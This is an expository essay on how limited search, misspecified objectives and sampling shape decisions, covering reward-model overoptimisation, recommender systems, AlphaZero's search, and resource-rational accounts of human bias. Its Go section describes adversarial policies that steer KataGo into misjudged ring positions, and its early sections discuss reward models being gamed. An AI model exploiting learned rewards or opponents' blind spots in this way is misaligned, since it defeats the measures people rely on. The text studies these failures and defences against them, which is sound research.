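Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models to find out which case applies in practice. The rewards for 16,000 replies from a chat model were approximately normal, while results for random text were less clear in one case. They also searched for text with unusually high rewards. Producing the best example 1% of the time would raise the average reward by about 0.03 at a KL divergence of 13, whereas heavy tails would allow large gains at a small divergence. However, both reward models were small, and the search covered only a tiny fraction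 of possible texts.

Light tails don't guarantee a good outcome either. Gao, Schulman and Hilton found that training too hard against a learned reward lowers true quality. Kwa and colleagues cite this result and suggest that errors and true value are not independent in practice. In their illustration, true values are normal with a standard deviation of 1, and only options worth between −1 and 1 have errors, which are also normal but more widely spread. Very high scores then come almost entirely from these mediocre options. Kwa and colleagues give the limiting true value as 0, but it should be 1, because an option worth 1 needs the least error to reach a given score. With either limit, selecting harder stops raising the true value of the chosen option.

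Quality can fall if raising the measured reward uses up something the measure omits. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) gives the example of a website that recommends content. Its designers care equally about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being, but they tell the program to maximise only the first two. Because attention is limited, the squares of the four scores can add up to at most 100. Suppose the site starts with scores of 1, 1, 7 and 7, for a total of 16. As the program shifts resources towards the first two, the total rises to 20, when all four scores are 5. It then falls to 14.1 as diversity and well-being drop to zero.

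Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that the loss from such a misspecified objective can exceed any limit if the omitted qualities can fall far enough. Their main condition is that, for any level of utility, the attainable states with at least that much utility lie within a bounded region. Letting people revise the objective as circumstances change can prevent the loss.

### When competence is the danger

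*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) makes the stronger claim that, when an objective is flawed, simple or random behaviour is safe and catastrophe comes from extraordinary competence. A humanoid robot controlled by an untrained neural network would fall over and lie there. A superintelligent robot that maximised a randomly chosen objective might change the world beyond recognition.

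They compare two baselines. V₀ is the best expected value that an agent can achieve by acting without any information about its environment or its designers' preferences. V₊ is the value it achieves by perfectly maximising an objective unrelated to those preferences, with outcomes worse than 0 counted as 0. A catastrophe is any result below a threshold V† that lies between the two. To avoid one, the objective must contain at least this much information about the designers' preferences:

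(1/p) · KL(V†‖V₊)

The KL divergence here compares two yes-or-no variables whose probabilities of "yes" are V† and V₊. The number p is the highest probability with which a capable agent could bring about any one outcome, averaged over possible environments. If V₊ is 0.001, V† is 0.5 and p is one in a billion, the designers must supply about 4 billion bits. With a million bits, the expected value could not exceed about 0.0024.

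The theorem assumes that the agent knows its environment perfectly, maximises its objective exactly and never receives a corrected objective. It also assumes that each outcome's value is independent of every other outcome's value and of what the agent can attain. Independence between outcomes is the least realistic of these conditions. It implies that learning one world is good reveals nothing about a world that differs by a single grain of sand. Human preferences are much more regular, so designers may need far less information than the formula suggests. The argument is more plausible for outcomes so unfamiliar that existing judgements provide little information about their value.

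The argument depends on random behaviour being safe, since the definition of catastrophe requires V₀ to be above V₊. This condition fits a robot lying on the floor, but random control of a nuclear reactor could be disastrous. The argument therefore applies best where the world is already in a good state that clumsy actions rarely disturb.

Under these conditions, an agent whose objective contains too little information ends up with an outcome about as good as one picked at random. Heavy-tailed errors have the same effect, but in that case the failure only wastes effort, because a random choice is an ordinary reply from the original language model. For this agent, a random choice is a random arrangement of the world, which would be a catastrophe.

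Marklund and colleagues also prove that limited competence can be useful. If some uninformed policies are better than others, even a tiny amount of information about preferences allows an agent to do better than V₀, provided that a strong enough KL penalty keeps it close to those policies. The theorem guarantees only that some objective and some penalty achieve this. It doesn't provide a way to find them or an estimate of the gain. The theory also leaves open whether the same danger applies to systems that stop learning before deployment, as most current ones do, because these no longer explicitly maximise anything.

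## Tree search with too few simulations: AlphaZero and Go programs

Programs such as AlphaZero, which plays chess, Go and shogi, can't examine every line of play, so they estimate each move's value from a limited number of trial continuations. With few trials, such a program stays close to the moves it already favours. This tendency corresponds to an exact objective, and the loss it causes shrinks as the program searches more. However, looking further ahead can amplify errors in judging positions, and opponents can lead even the strongest Go programs into positions that the programs misjudge despite an enormous search.

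### How AlphaZero chooses a move

AlphaZero combines a neural network with *Monte Carlo tree search*. For any position, the network produces a value, which estimates how well the game will go, and a *prior policy*, which gives each legal move a probability. The prior policy reflects which moves the program would tend to play without searching.

The search consists of *simulations*, which Frankston and Howard (2026), in *Accelerating Monte-Carlo Tree Search with Optimized Posterior Policies*, describe step by step. Each simulation starts at the current position and moves down the tree of positions that the program has already examined. At every position it takes the move a with the highest score:

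score(a) = Q(a) + c · prior(a) · √N / (1 + n(a))

Here Q(a) is the average value of the simulations that have taken move a, n(a) is the number of those simulations, N is the sum of n(a) over all moves from that position, and c is a constant. When a simulation reaches a new position, the program adds the position to the tree and evaluates it with the network. It then updates the averages along the path, reversing the sign where the opponent is to move.

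The second term of the score favours moves to which the network gives a high probability and moves that have been tried few times. When the simulations run out, the program either plays the move with the highest visit count n(a) or picks a move at random with probability proportional to n(a). During training, the network is also trained to match the visit counts, so the result of one search affects which moves later searches favour.

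### What the visit counts maximise

AlphaZero's designers chose the selection rule by hand. Grill and colleagues (2020), in *Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization*, showed that it nevertheless approximates the solution to a precise problem. Let y(a) be move a's share of the simulations, counting one extra visit for each move to avoid dividing by zero. The shares track the distribution that maximises

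Σ y(a) · Q(a) − λ · KL(prior‖y)

λ = c√N / (number of moves + N)

The first term is the expected value, and the second is a penalty for departing from the prior policy. The slope of this objective with respect to y(a) is Q(a) + λ · prior(a)/y(a), which is the selection rule's score in a different form. Each simulation therefore goes to the move for which a larger share of visits would improve the objective fastest. Extra visits lower a move's score, so the scores gradually converge. Frankston and Howard point out that the exact solution is the distribution that makes all the scores equal.

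Suppose a program has two moves to choose from. Its habitual move has a prior of 0.9 and a value of 0, and the better move has a prior of 0.1 and a value of 0.5. The exact solution for c = 1.25 follows.

| Simulations | λ | Share of the better move | Average value loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.33 | 48% | 0.26 |
| 100 | 0.12 | 79% | 0.11 |
| 1,000 | 0.04 | 93% | 0.04 |

The last column assumes the program picks its move at random, with these shares as the probabilities. The actual visit counts closely match the shares. If the two values stay fixed, the selection rule gives each move five of the first ten simulations.

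We can thus state exactly what a program with little search effectively maximises: expected value plus a preference for its habitual moves. This preference weakens roughly as 1/√N. The average loss is at most λ times the combined prior of the inferior moves, so it shrinks smoothly to zero as the search grows. If the program always plays its most visited move, it switches to the better one after about 12 simulations. If the moves differed in value by only 0.05, it would need about 1,600, but the mistake would lose a tenth as much value.

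The order of the arguments in the KL divergence matters here too. Because the prior comes first, the penalty becomes infinite if any move with a positive prior gets no share, so the program never completely abandons a bad move. With the opposite order, the solution would be a softmax policy, as in planning by inference, and the better move's share would rise from 34% after 10 simulations to over 99.9% after 1,000.

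All this concerns the values the search has found so far, which may be wrong. The search may take a long time to try a good move with a tiny prior. If untried moves start with a value of 0 and the habitual move is worth 0.5, the search would first try a move with a prior of 0.001 after about 160,000 simulations. The narrow bandit agent neglected the better arm for the same reason.

### Replacing the counts with the exact solution

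If visit counts only approximate the solution, a program might do better by computing the solution directly, which takes little extra work once the search has estimated the value of each move. Grill and colleagues expected this to help most when simulations are scarce. Five simulations can't give a move 48% of the visits, for example. If the search discovers late that a move is good, the exact solution changes at once, but the counts need many more simulations to reflect the discovery.

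The idea was tested with a scaled-down version of MuZero, a relative of AlphaZero that searches a learned model of its environment. On the video game Ms Pacman, which has at most 18 actions, using the exact solution instead of visit counts led to much faster learning and higher final scores with 5 simulations per step. From about 24 simulations, the two versions reached similar scores. The exact solution also helped on simulated-robot tasks with few simulations. Most of the gain at 5 simulations came from training the network on the exact solution. At 50, the small remaining gain came mainly from using the exact solution to choose moves inside the search.

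Solving the objective more accurately helps here because the objective already accounts for limited search. It keeps the policy close to the prior when there is little evidence. In planning by inference, by contrast, the exact solution made the agent reckless because the objective was wrong.

Frankston and Howard use the exact solution at every position in the tree. Their program distributes its simulations according to the prior policy without adapting as results come in. This makes the search less selective but lets the network evaluate many positions at once. In three board games, it trained networks of similar quality in about a third of the time.

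### When looking further ahead makes decisions worse

Around 1980, the computer scientist Dana Nau found that in some games deeper search leads to worse decisions, an effect known as *game-tree pathology*. Judea Pearl later analysed why it happens. Their work concerned *minimax* search, which examines every sequence of moves to a fixed depth, estimates the value of the final positions, and works backwards, assuming each player chooses the move that looks best for them.

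The backward step can amplify errors. In a game with two moves in every position and no draws, the player to move is losing if both moves lead to positions that are winning for the opponent. If the evaluation mislabels either of those positions, the losing player looks like a winner. Searching deeper adds more estimates, and the players choose the extreme ones, as in the optimizer's curse.

The table shows what happens if the evaluation mislabels 5% of positions at every depth and wins and losses at the end of the game are independent of one another. The program has two moves to choose from, one winning and one losing.

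| Further moves searched after each option | Chance of choosing the losing move |
|---|---|
| 0 | 5% |
| 2 | 7% |
| 4 | 11% |
| 8 | 20% |

No stable objective explains these extra mistakes, because they depend on which positions the evaluation mislabels. But for any fixed depth, the chance of a mistake approaches zero as the evaluation's error rate approaches zero.

The effect depends on unusual conditions. In this example, deeper search would help if the evaluation's error rate fell by more than about a third with every two moves, which is plausible in games where positions become easier to judge towards the end. Nau also found that the effect disappears when neighbouring positions tend to have similar values, as they do in most real games. Pearl pointed out that some lines of play end early, and a search that reaches such an ending gives the exact result rather than an estimate. AlphaZero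 is also somewhat protected because it averages evaluations over many simulations, so one mistaken evaluation changes the average only slightly.

Strong game programs generally play better with more search, but an opponent can find a type of position in which the program's evaluation is badly wrong and steer the game towards it.

### Opponents that look for blind spots

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid to surround territory, and a player captures a group of enemy stones by filling all the empty points next to it. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo learned by playing against itself, much as AlphaZero did.

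The adversary started from a random network and learned only from games against fixed copies of KataGo. A program trained by self-play searches as if its opponent would choose moves the same way it does. The adversary's search instead predicted the opponent's replies by running KataGo's network, although the adversary had no access to that network's weights. Training began against early, weak versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones as the adversary improved.

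The first adversary tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the scoring rules. It beat KataGo in 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search, and its training took 0.13% as much computation as KataGo's. A simple rule against passing too early stopped this attack completely, so Wang and colleagues trained a second adversary against KataGo with that rule added.

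The second adversary lures KataGo into forming a large ring of stones, then surrounds and captures the ring. For most of the game, KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at over 99%, and the estimate often drops sharply only one move before the capture. The table shows the adversary's success against the original KataGo at different amounts of search. Search is measured in *visits*, roughly the number of simulations per move.

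| KataGo's visits per move | Games won by the adversary |
|---|---|
| No search | 100% |
| 4,096 | 97% |
| 1 million | 82% |
| 10 million | 72% |

At 4,096 visits, KataGo already plays much better than the best humans in ordinary games. Ten million visits take over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware. Search seems to help, but very slowly. The last two figures come from only 50 games each, so the difference between them could be due to chance.

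The preference for habitual moves can't explain these defeats. With c at 1.25, λ would be only about 0.0004 after 10 million simulations, so the program's choices would be almost optimal by its own estimates. But those estimates are wrong, and the search either never reaches the capture or gives it too little weight until it is too late.

The adversary beats KataGo, which beats professionals, but the adversary itself loses to amateurs. A Go expert among the paper's authors studied its games and then used the same strategy without a computer's help, winning over 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server. The expert won even after giving the program a nine-stone head start, which would normally make a professional who received it almost certain to win. The adversary also won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other strong programs it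 had not trained against.

### Attempts at defence

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began using positions with a ring attack under way to start 0.08% of its training games. The original adversary soon stopped winning, except against versions with almost no search. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against a protected network from May 2023, and it won 47% of games at 4,096 visits with a slightly different ring attack.

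In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences more thoroughly. The first was KataGo's own continuing training on such positions. The second trained an adversary and then a defender in each of nine rounds. The third replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which builds up information about the board from small patches, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. KataGo's developer had suggested that convolutional networks might learn a local method of judging whether a group is safe, and that this method fails on large rings.

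Each defence faced an adversary trained specifically against it. The table gives the results at 65,536 visits. Its figure for the 2023 network comes from *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the research by the institute FAR.AI.

| Defended program | Games won by a newly trained adversary |
|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 56% |
| After nine rounds of attack and defence | 42% |
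| Vision transformer | 78% |

These defences have some effect. The 2023 network lost 65% of games at 4,096 visits, but less than half that share at 65,536. The nine-round defender also reliably beat all the earlier adversaries it had trained against. But training its final adversary with only 26% as much computation as the defender was enough to find another variation of the ring attack. To a human player, the variations look much alike and are about equally easy to counter.

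The transformer lost too, so the network's design is unlikely to be the cause. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, because a program that plays only opponents like itself may rarely see large rings under attack, and can learn a way of judging groups that works everywhere else. Another adversary exploited a different weakness, beating the December 2023 network in 91% of games at 512 visits by inducing it to give away two stones for no benefit. This attack worked less well when the network searched more.

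Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, report more encouraging figures for a network that alternates convolutional and transformer layers. On 24 recorded games by the original ring adversary, this network reduced the attack's estimated chance of success from 70% to 24%. However, they did not train a new adversary against it, and KataGo's own defence also looked successful until someone trained a new adversary against that.

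Tseng and colleagues conclude that blocking any fixed attack takes little computation, and that training against a large enough collection of attacks might block them all. The obstacle is finding the attacks. In the nine-round experiment, this took 18 times as much computation as learning to resist them. The researchers also suggest training against a varied population of opponents, or updating the program while it is in use.

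Their tests end with the May 2024 network, so it is unclear how well KataGo's 2026 networks would withstand a new adversary. The Chinese champion Ke Jie, who lost all three games of a 2017 match against AlphaGo, AlphaZero's predecessor, believes that the weakness remains. According to 凤凰网's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026), Ke said in a livestream that people can beat the best programs, even after giving them nine stones, by playing as if they were stupid and making messy moves that the program follows until its position collapses. This is only an anecdote, but it fits the earlier experiments.

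KataGo is still hard to beat with ordinary play. *'알파고 충격 10년' AI 넘어선 '신'의 한수…신진서, 카타고에 역전승* (강, 2026) reports that Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat it two games to one in July 2026. But *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (羊城晚报, 2026) adds that Shin had a two-stone head start, worth about 17 points, and that KataGo had only 20 seconds per move. In the second game, Shin settled large areas early to protect his lead, a conventional strategy that doesn't depend on a blind spot in KataGo.

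### Typical positions and chosen ones

KataGo responds to the ring attack as if large rings of stones were safe. A false belief explains this better than an objective that gives no weight to losing the stones, because KataGo's estimate of its chances drops sharply once its search finds the capture. With either description, a person can predict KataGo's play in new games well enough to exploit the weakness by hand, so the failure is systematic.

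How much the program loses depends on who chooses the positions. Suppose it badly misjudges one in a million of the positions that arise in ordinary games. If it meets these positions only by chance, its average loss is tiny and shrinks with the error rate. But an opponent who can reliably reach one of them wins nearly every game, and would still do so if they were a thousand times rarer. Against such an opponent, a lower average error doesn't guarantee a smaller loss, though the loss can't exceed the value of one game.

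Ordinary use is also a poor way to discover such errors. Enthusiasts and professionals had played and analysed games with KataGo since 2019, but as far as Wang and colleagues know, none had exploited either weakness before the adversaries did.

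## People who judge from a few mental samples

People have to decide for themselves how long to think, unlike a Go program whose engineer sets the number of simulations it runs. Some psychologists argue that people imagine only a few possibilities before most decisions, and that this is often sensible because thinking takes time. They also argue that some familiar biases, such as overestimating the chance of rare disasters, follow from making good use of those few possibilities.

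### The price of thinking

Lieder and Griffiths (2020) set out this approach, resource rationality, in *Resource-rational analysis*. A resource-rational mind uses the mental procedure h that maximises

E[ utility of the action h leads to ] − E[ cost of running h ]

*Monitor-Generate-Verify (MGV)* (2025) describes the value of a computation as how much it is expected to improve the decision, minus the resources spent deliberating, including time and effort. Once this value falls below zero, the mind should stop thinking and act.

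*The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (2026) explains that this approach adds a penalty for thinking to the agent's utility function. A hasty answer can then be optimal for an effective objective that includes the thinker's time. The value losses below exclude this penalty, so they measure what people lose by stopping early.

### One sample or many?

Vul, Goodman and colleagues asked in *One and Done?* (2014) how much worse decisions become if people base them on a few *samples*. A sample is one imagined state of the world, and each state comes to mind with a frequency proportional to its probability. For example, a driver choosing between a bridge and a tunnel might imagine the traffic once and take whichever route is faster in that scenario.

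Let p be the probability that the better option turns out to be right, and q the probability that most of the samples favour it. The person is then right with probability

qp + (1 − q)(1 − p)

If p is 0.7, a single sample favours the better option 70% of the time (q = 0.7), and the person is right 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of the time. With three samples, q rises to 0.784. The last column of the table averages over problems in which p is equally likely to be anything from 0.5 to 1.

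| Samples | Correct if p is 0.7 | Correct on average |
|---|---|---|
| None (random guess) | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 58% | 67% |
| 3 | 61% | 70% |
| 11 | 67% | 73% |
| Exact inference | 70% | 75% |

On average, the first sample provides two thirds of the possible improvement. Deciding from one sample is at most 12.5 percentage points less accurate than exact inference.

Whether more samples are worthwhile depends on how long they take. Suppose someone repeatedly chooses between two options, a correct choice earns $1, a wrong one earns nothing, and acting takes one second. In 100 seconds, someone who guesses at random earns about $50. If a sample also takes a second, someone who draws one before each choice can make only 50 choices and earn at most $50, even if every choice is right. When a mistake loses as much as a correct choice gains, Vul and colleagues find that one sample per decision earns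 the most over time if acting takes less than about ten times as long as sampling. They speculate that acting takes about ten times as long as sampling in many laboratory tasks.

The idea that people use few samples comes from the spread of their answers. When people predict the total baking time of a cake that has been in the oven for 45 minutes, the median answer is close to the ideal prediction, but individual answers vary about as much as single draws from the posterior distribution would. Mozer, Pashler and Homaei objected that the apparent optimality comes from averaging over many people. They reproduced the data by assuming that each person used only two samples, and concluded that this was a different theory from ideal inference. Vul and colleagues accept that people use few samples but argue that using so few can be the best way to approximate the ideal.

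If Vul and colleagues are right, people should draw more samples when more is at stake. They tested this with 25 studies in which people repeatedly chose between two options that paid off with different probabilities. The estimated number of samples rose with the reward for choosing well (a correlation of 0.61). However, they inferred the number of samples from how consistently people chose the better option, and higher stakes could also make people more consistent in other ways, such as by improving their attention.

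### Why extreme outcomes deserve more samples

These calculations assume that all mistakes are equally bad. A person who samples outcomes in proportion to their probability can easily miss one that is far worse than the rest. *Over-representation of extreme events in decision-making reflects rational use of cognitive resources* (Lieder, Griffiths and Hsu) gives the example of Russian roulette, with a one-in-six chance of death. Someone would need 51 samples to be 99.99% sure of imagining death at least once. They would need almost 700,000 samples to have even a 50% chance of imagining a one-in-a-million disaster, such as a fatal crash while riding a motorcycle without a helmet.

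Their solution borrows *importance sampling* from statistics. The mind draws outcomes from a distribution q that differs from the true probabilities p, then gives each outcome o a weight to correct for the difference:

estimate = Σ w(o) · u(o) / Σ w(o), where w(o) = p(o) / q(o)

The sums run over the s outcomes drawn. The best q is the one that makes the estimate most accurate. An estimate's expected squared error is its squared bias plus its variance, which measures how much it varies from one set of samples to another. As s grows, the squared bias shrinks as 1/s² and the variance only as 1/s, so Lieder and colleagues minimise the variance. This is approximately

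(1/s) · Σ p(o)² · (u(o) − ū)² / q(o)

Here the sum is over all possible outcomes, and ū is the true expected utility. At the minimum, shifting a little probability from one outcome to another must leave the variance unchanged. This requires p(o)² · (u(o) − ū)² / q(o)² to be the same for every outcome, so

q(o) ∝ p(o) · |u(o) − ū|

The mind should therefore imagine an outcome more often the further its utility is from the average, ū, whether the outcome is good or bad. Lieder and colleagues call this *utility-weighted sampling*. The mind doesn't know ū in advance, so it uses the average of past outcomes in similar situations, or zero if it has no reason to expect a gain or a loss. Loss-calibrated inference likewise gives more weight to outcomes that matter for the decision.

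The derivation is weakest for very small samples, where the bias can be large. With one sample, the weights cancel out and the estimate is the utility of the outcome drawn. In Russian roulette that outcome is almost always death, so the estimate is about six times as bad as the true average, though it still leads to the right decision.

The mind chooses between two actions by sampling differences in utility between them. A gamble with a 10% chance of winning $99 and a 90% chance of losing $1 is worth $9 on average, so it is a better choice than a sure gain of $1. Compared with the sure dollar, the gamble does $98 better if it wins and $2 worse if it loses.

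| Outcome of gamble | Probability | Probability × size of difference | Share of samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win | 10% | 9.8 | 84% |
| Lose | 90% | 1.8 | 16% |

Dividing by the size of each difference then turns the estimate into a count of the samples that favour each action. With two samples and ties broken at random, the person takes the gamble 84% of the time. Someone who sampled two outcomes at their true frequencies and averaged the results would take it 19% of the time, because they would usually imagine losing twice.

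### Experiments on memory and choice

If this theory is correct, people should overestimate the frequency of extreme events. Lieder and colleagues asked 100 people how many American adults had experienced various events in 2015, and excluded 22 who failed attention checks. Across 37 events, the more extreme people judged an event to be, the more they overestimated its frequency (a rank correlation of 0.46). Their average estimate was about 160 times the true figure for murder and ten times for suicide, but about right for headaches. The extreme events also tended to be rare, though, and people may overestimate rare events for other reasons.

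Madan, Ludvig and Spetch removed this difference in frequency in an experiment that Lieder and colleagues reanalysed. Participants repeatedly chose between doors that won or lost them points. One choice was between a sure 20 points and an even chance of 40 or nothing, and another was between losing 20 points for sure and an even chance of losing 40 or nothing. The extreme outcomes (winning or losing 40) were as common as the neutral ones, but people tended to remember them first and overestimate their frequency. By the end, participants took the risk in 45% of choices between gains and 35% of choices between losses. When the experimenters added 40 points to every outcome, the figures were 55% and 14%.

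Utility-weighted sampling explains both patterns, because a memorable win encourages risk and a memorable loss discourages it. After Lieder and colleagues fitted the model to the participants' choices, it also predicted the direction of their memory biases, but often overestimated their size. The bias did not lower the participants' average payoff, because the risky and safe doors were worth the same on average.

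The model also did fairly well on 60 choices between described gambles from a prediction competition. Its predictions of how often people would take the riskier option were typically off by about 16 percentage points, compared with 29 for a standard version of prospect theory, a leading account of risky choice, and 11 for the best models. Utility-weighted sampling did not reproduce some well-known effects that seem to depend on probabilities alone.

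The model can explain why the same person might buy both lottery tickets and insurance only with the further assumption that the mind perceives utilities with some noise. This noise often reverses the apparent direction of a small difference in utility, but rarely that of a large one. Someone considering a lottery ticket may therefore mistake the small cost of losing for a benefit, but will hardly ever mistake the jackpot for a loss. The model predicts that people will buy a $2 ticket worth about $1 on average almost half the times they consider it, and will accept insurance priced 30% above its expected value 37% of the time.

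### Anchoring as an adjustment stopped early

Vul and colleagues assume that each sample is drawn independently from the exact posterior. Producing even one such sample can take many steps. In *Markov chain Monte Carlo*, a standard sampling method, a program starts from a guess and repeatedly proposes a small change, which it accepts or rejects based on how plausible the new guess is. After enough steps the starting point no longer matters, but if the program stops early, its guess remains too close to where it began.

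This resembles *anchoring*, people's tendency to give estimates too close to the first number they consider. Suppose someone's first guess is 10 minutes off, each adjustment removes a fifth of the remaining error, and an adjustment is worth the effort only if it removes more than half a minute of error. Seven adjustments are worth making, and they leave an error of about two minutes. If errors matter twice as much, ten adjustments are worth making, and they leave about one minute. The person can't see the error, so they would have to learn from similar problems how many adjustments are usually worthwhile.

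Lieder, Griffiths and two co-authors tested this theory by asking people to estimate when a bus would arrive, while varying the penalties for taking time and for making errors. Wesslen, Markant and colleagues (2020) report in *Using Resource-Rational Analysis to Understand Cognitive Biases in Interactive Data Visualizations* that the theory predicts the most anchoring when time is penalized and errors are not, and that anchoring did vary with the penalties. Incentives for accuracy reduced anchoring whether people came up with the first number themselves or the experimenters supplied it. An earlier view held that incentives help only with self-generated numbers.

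### Can any result count against the theory?

Critics object that researchers can make almost any bias look rational by deciding afterwards how much effort each way of thinking takes. If we assume that every alternative takes extreme effort, whatever people do becomes optimal. Lieder and Griffiths themselves note that infinitely many mechanisms could produce any given observation. *On the Complexity of Bayesian Signal Processing* (2026) points out that such models usually take a mental limitation as given, and that they can predict either a rough heuristic or a muted response to new evidence, depending on how they represent the effort involved.

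The fitted models give some support to this objection. Lieder and colleagues estimated that people draw between 1 and 10 samples, depending on the experiment and the version of the model. One version fit the choices between doors only if participants initially expected an average of 560 points, when the most they could win was 40 or 80. Lieder and colleagues acknowledge that, without an independent measure of people's mental resources, they can show only that these biases could be rational in principle.

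Biases that persist at high stakes are another difficulty. Lieder and colleagues note that people give too much weight to extreme outcomes even on the television show *Deal or No Deal*, where contestants can win large sums. Saving time seems a poor explanation if an extra second of thought is worth far less than the prize. They reply that people appear to use more samples on the show than in low-stakes experiments, and that their model can account for the remaining bias. This is plausible, but if the theory fits both biases that disappear at high stakes and biases that persist, neither result is strong evidence for it.

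In response to commentaries on their article, Lieder and Griffiths describe resource-rational analysis as an advance in method. Researchers assume certain limits, work out the best procedure within them, test its predictions, and revise the assumptions if the predictions fail. An experiment can therefore refute a particular model but not the approach. The approach can still be useful, and Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, recommend it for inferring people's preferences from their behaviour because any list of known biases may be incomplete.

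Tests would be more decisive if researchers measured in advance how long it takes to produce a sample, then calculated how far incentives should reduce a bias, as Lieder and colleagues suggest. If a sample took 50 milliseconds, for instance, someone with ten seconds to think could draw 200. A large bias that remained despite a generous reward for accuracy would then be hard to explain as a way of saving time.

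The model can also be tested on choices between a gamble and its average payoff, where it predicts that more thinking should make people's preferences more biased. If noise makes each sample favour the gamble 52% of the time, a person using one sample takes the gamble 52% of the time, but a person using 101 takes it about 66% of the time. A theory that attributes the bias to carelessness would predict the opposite. Researchers would need to specify in advance which choices the prediction covers, because Lieder and colleagues also expect time pressure to make people's attitudes to risk less consistent.

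### A changed objective or a good estimate of the old one?

In its basic form, utility-weighted sampling estimates the original objective. Suppose someone is comparing two options. Let G be the average amount by which the better option beats the other, counting cases where it does worse as zero, and let L be the same average for the other option. The better option's expected utility is higher by G − L, and a single sample favours it with probability G / (G + L), which is always more than half. Taking more samples brings the probability of favouring the better option closer to 1, whereas an agent that actually wanted to avoid extremes would keep avoiding them however long it thought.

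People's inconsistency also counts against a changed objective. Consider an 80% chance of $1 and a 40% chance of $2, which are worth the same on average. In experiments with pairs like this, most people put a higher price on the riskier gamble, but many then choose the safer one. A changed utility function would rank the gambles the same way in both tasks. Utility-weighted sampling can explain the difference, because people focus on the $2 prize when pricing and on the differences between the gambles when choosing. But the model also predicts many reversals in the other direction, which are rare in practice.

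The perceptual noise is different because more samples don't remove its effect. Someone with this noise behaves as though they liked long shots and feared unlikely losses, and that description predicts their choices in new gambles. Anchoring doesn't reveal a stable objective, since the estimate shifts towards whatever number came first, but anyone who knows that number can still predict the direction of the error.

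The answers also differ on the size of the loss. Vul and colleagues say that sampling methods get worse only gradually as the number of samples falls. As with the reactor controller, this depends on a fixed limit to the stakes, at least for someone who samples outcomes at their true frequencies, because that person may never imagine the disaster.

With utility-weighted sampling and no noise, the average loss from deciding on one sample is

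(G − L) · L / (G + L)

This is always less than L, however large G is. In the gamble with the $99 prize, it is $1.24. Suppose a fatal crash lowers the motorcyclist's utility by a billion units and riding without a helmet raises it by at most one. Sampling at the true frequencies then loses almost 1,000 units on average, while utility-weighted sampling loses less than one.

A biased memory that is useful for one purpose can still lead to bad decisions when people use it for another. Someone who overestimates how common murder is because murders are memorable may avoid real dangers, but would be a poor judge of how to divide a public safety budget.

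The limit on the loss also depends on having the right outcomes in memory. When people learn the odds from experience, they tend to give rare events too little weight, partly because they may never have encountered one. In Lieder and colleagues' model, people can't recall an outcome that has left no trace in memory, however extreme. A motorcyclist who has never seen or heard of a fatal crash would therefore ride without a helmet, and the potential loss would again have no upper limit.

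## People who plan with pruned and simplified models

The people in the last section mostly chose between outcomes one step away. When people have to plan several moves ahead, they tend to stop considering a path once it turns unpleasant, look ahead mainly where it seems worth the effort, and ignore objects that seem irrelevant. These shortcuts don't change their objective, but can make their choices look like those of someone who wants something else.

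### Stopping at a large loss

Huys, Eshel and colleagues (2012), in *Bonsai Trees in Your Head*, asked 46 volunteers to move between six boxes on a screen. From each box, two buttons led to two other boxes, and every move won or lost a fixed amount of money. After memorising the layout, the volunteers had to make between two and eight moves and earn as much as they could in total. A move could win 20 or 140 pence, lose 20 pence, or lose a larger amount (70, 100 or 140 pence, depending on the group).

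A three-move problem from the task shows how a shortcut can go wrong. One path starts with the large loss, followed by a loss of 20 pence and a gain of 140 pence. The best path that avoids the large loss loses 20 pence overall. The table shows how a planner would value the first path if they sometimes stopped looking ahead at the large loss and counted everything after it as zero.

| Large loss | True total | Estimate if the planner always stops | Average estimate if the planner stops half the time |
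|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | +50 | −70 | −10 |
| 100 | +20 | −100 | −40 |
| 140 | −20 | −140 | −80 |

A planner who always stops chooses the other path and forfeits 70 pence in the first group, 40 in the second and nothing in the third. A planner who stops half the time and relies on the average estimate makes this mistake only in the second group.

Huys and colleagues call this shortcut *pruning*. In their model, the value of a move is

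value = payoff + (1 − γ) · value of the best next move

Here γ is the probability that the person stops looking ahead at that point, with one value after a large loss and another after any other move. The estimated γ was higher after a large loss for 40 of the 46 volunteers. The best version of the model predicted 91% of choices, compared with 77% for a model in which people consider every sequence. The best version also included a learned attraction to boxes that had often led to money. With only one move left, volunteers often went to a box that usually led to the 140-pence prize, even though that move lost them 20 pence and the alternative would have won them 20.

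Volunteers pruned about equally in all three groups, even though pruning didn't lower their payoffs in one group and lowered them a lot in another. Huys and colleagues conclude that pruning is a reflex rather than a calculated way to save effort. This is plausible, but with about 15 people in each group, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference. The volunteers also had only 24 practice rounds to learn the payoffs.

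The pruning effect is fairly robust. Faulkner, Huys and colleagues (2022) found it again in 61 people in *A comparison of 'pruning' during multi-step planning in depressed and healthy individuals*. They found no link with depression, although the first experiment had linked pruning to mild depressive symptoms. *Computational Mechanisms Underlying Multi-Step Planning Deficits in Methamphetamine Use Disorder* (2024) used the 70-pence version of the payoffs, where pruning loses the most money, and a model with pruning again fitted best.

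People who prune have an effective objective that we can state exactly. The formula above gives the correct values for a different game, which ends with probability γ after each move. People who prune therefore act as if they were maximising their winnings in a game that is likely to end just after a large loss. For fixed payoffs, the value they lose by pruning falls to zero as γ does, but it has no upper limit if the prize that follows a large loss can be of any size.

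### A shortcut or a dislike of losses?

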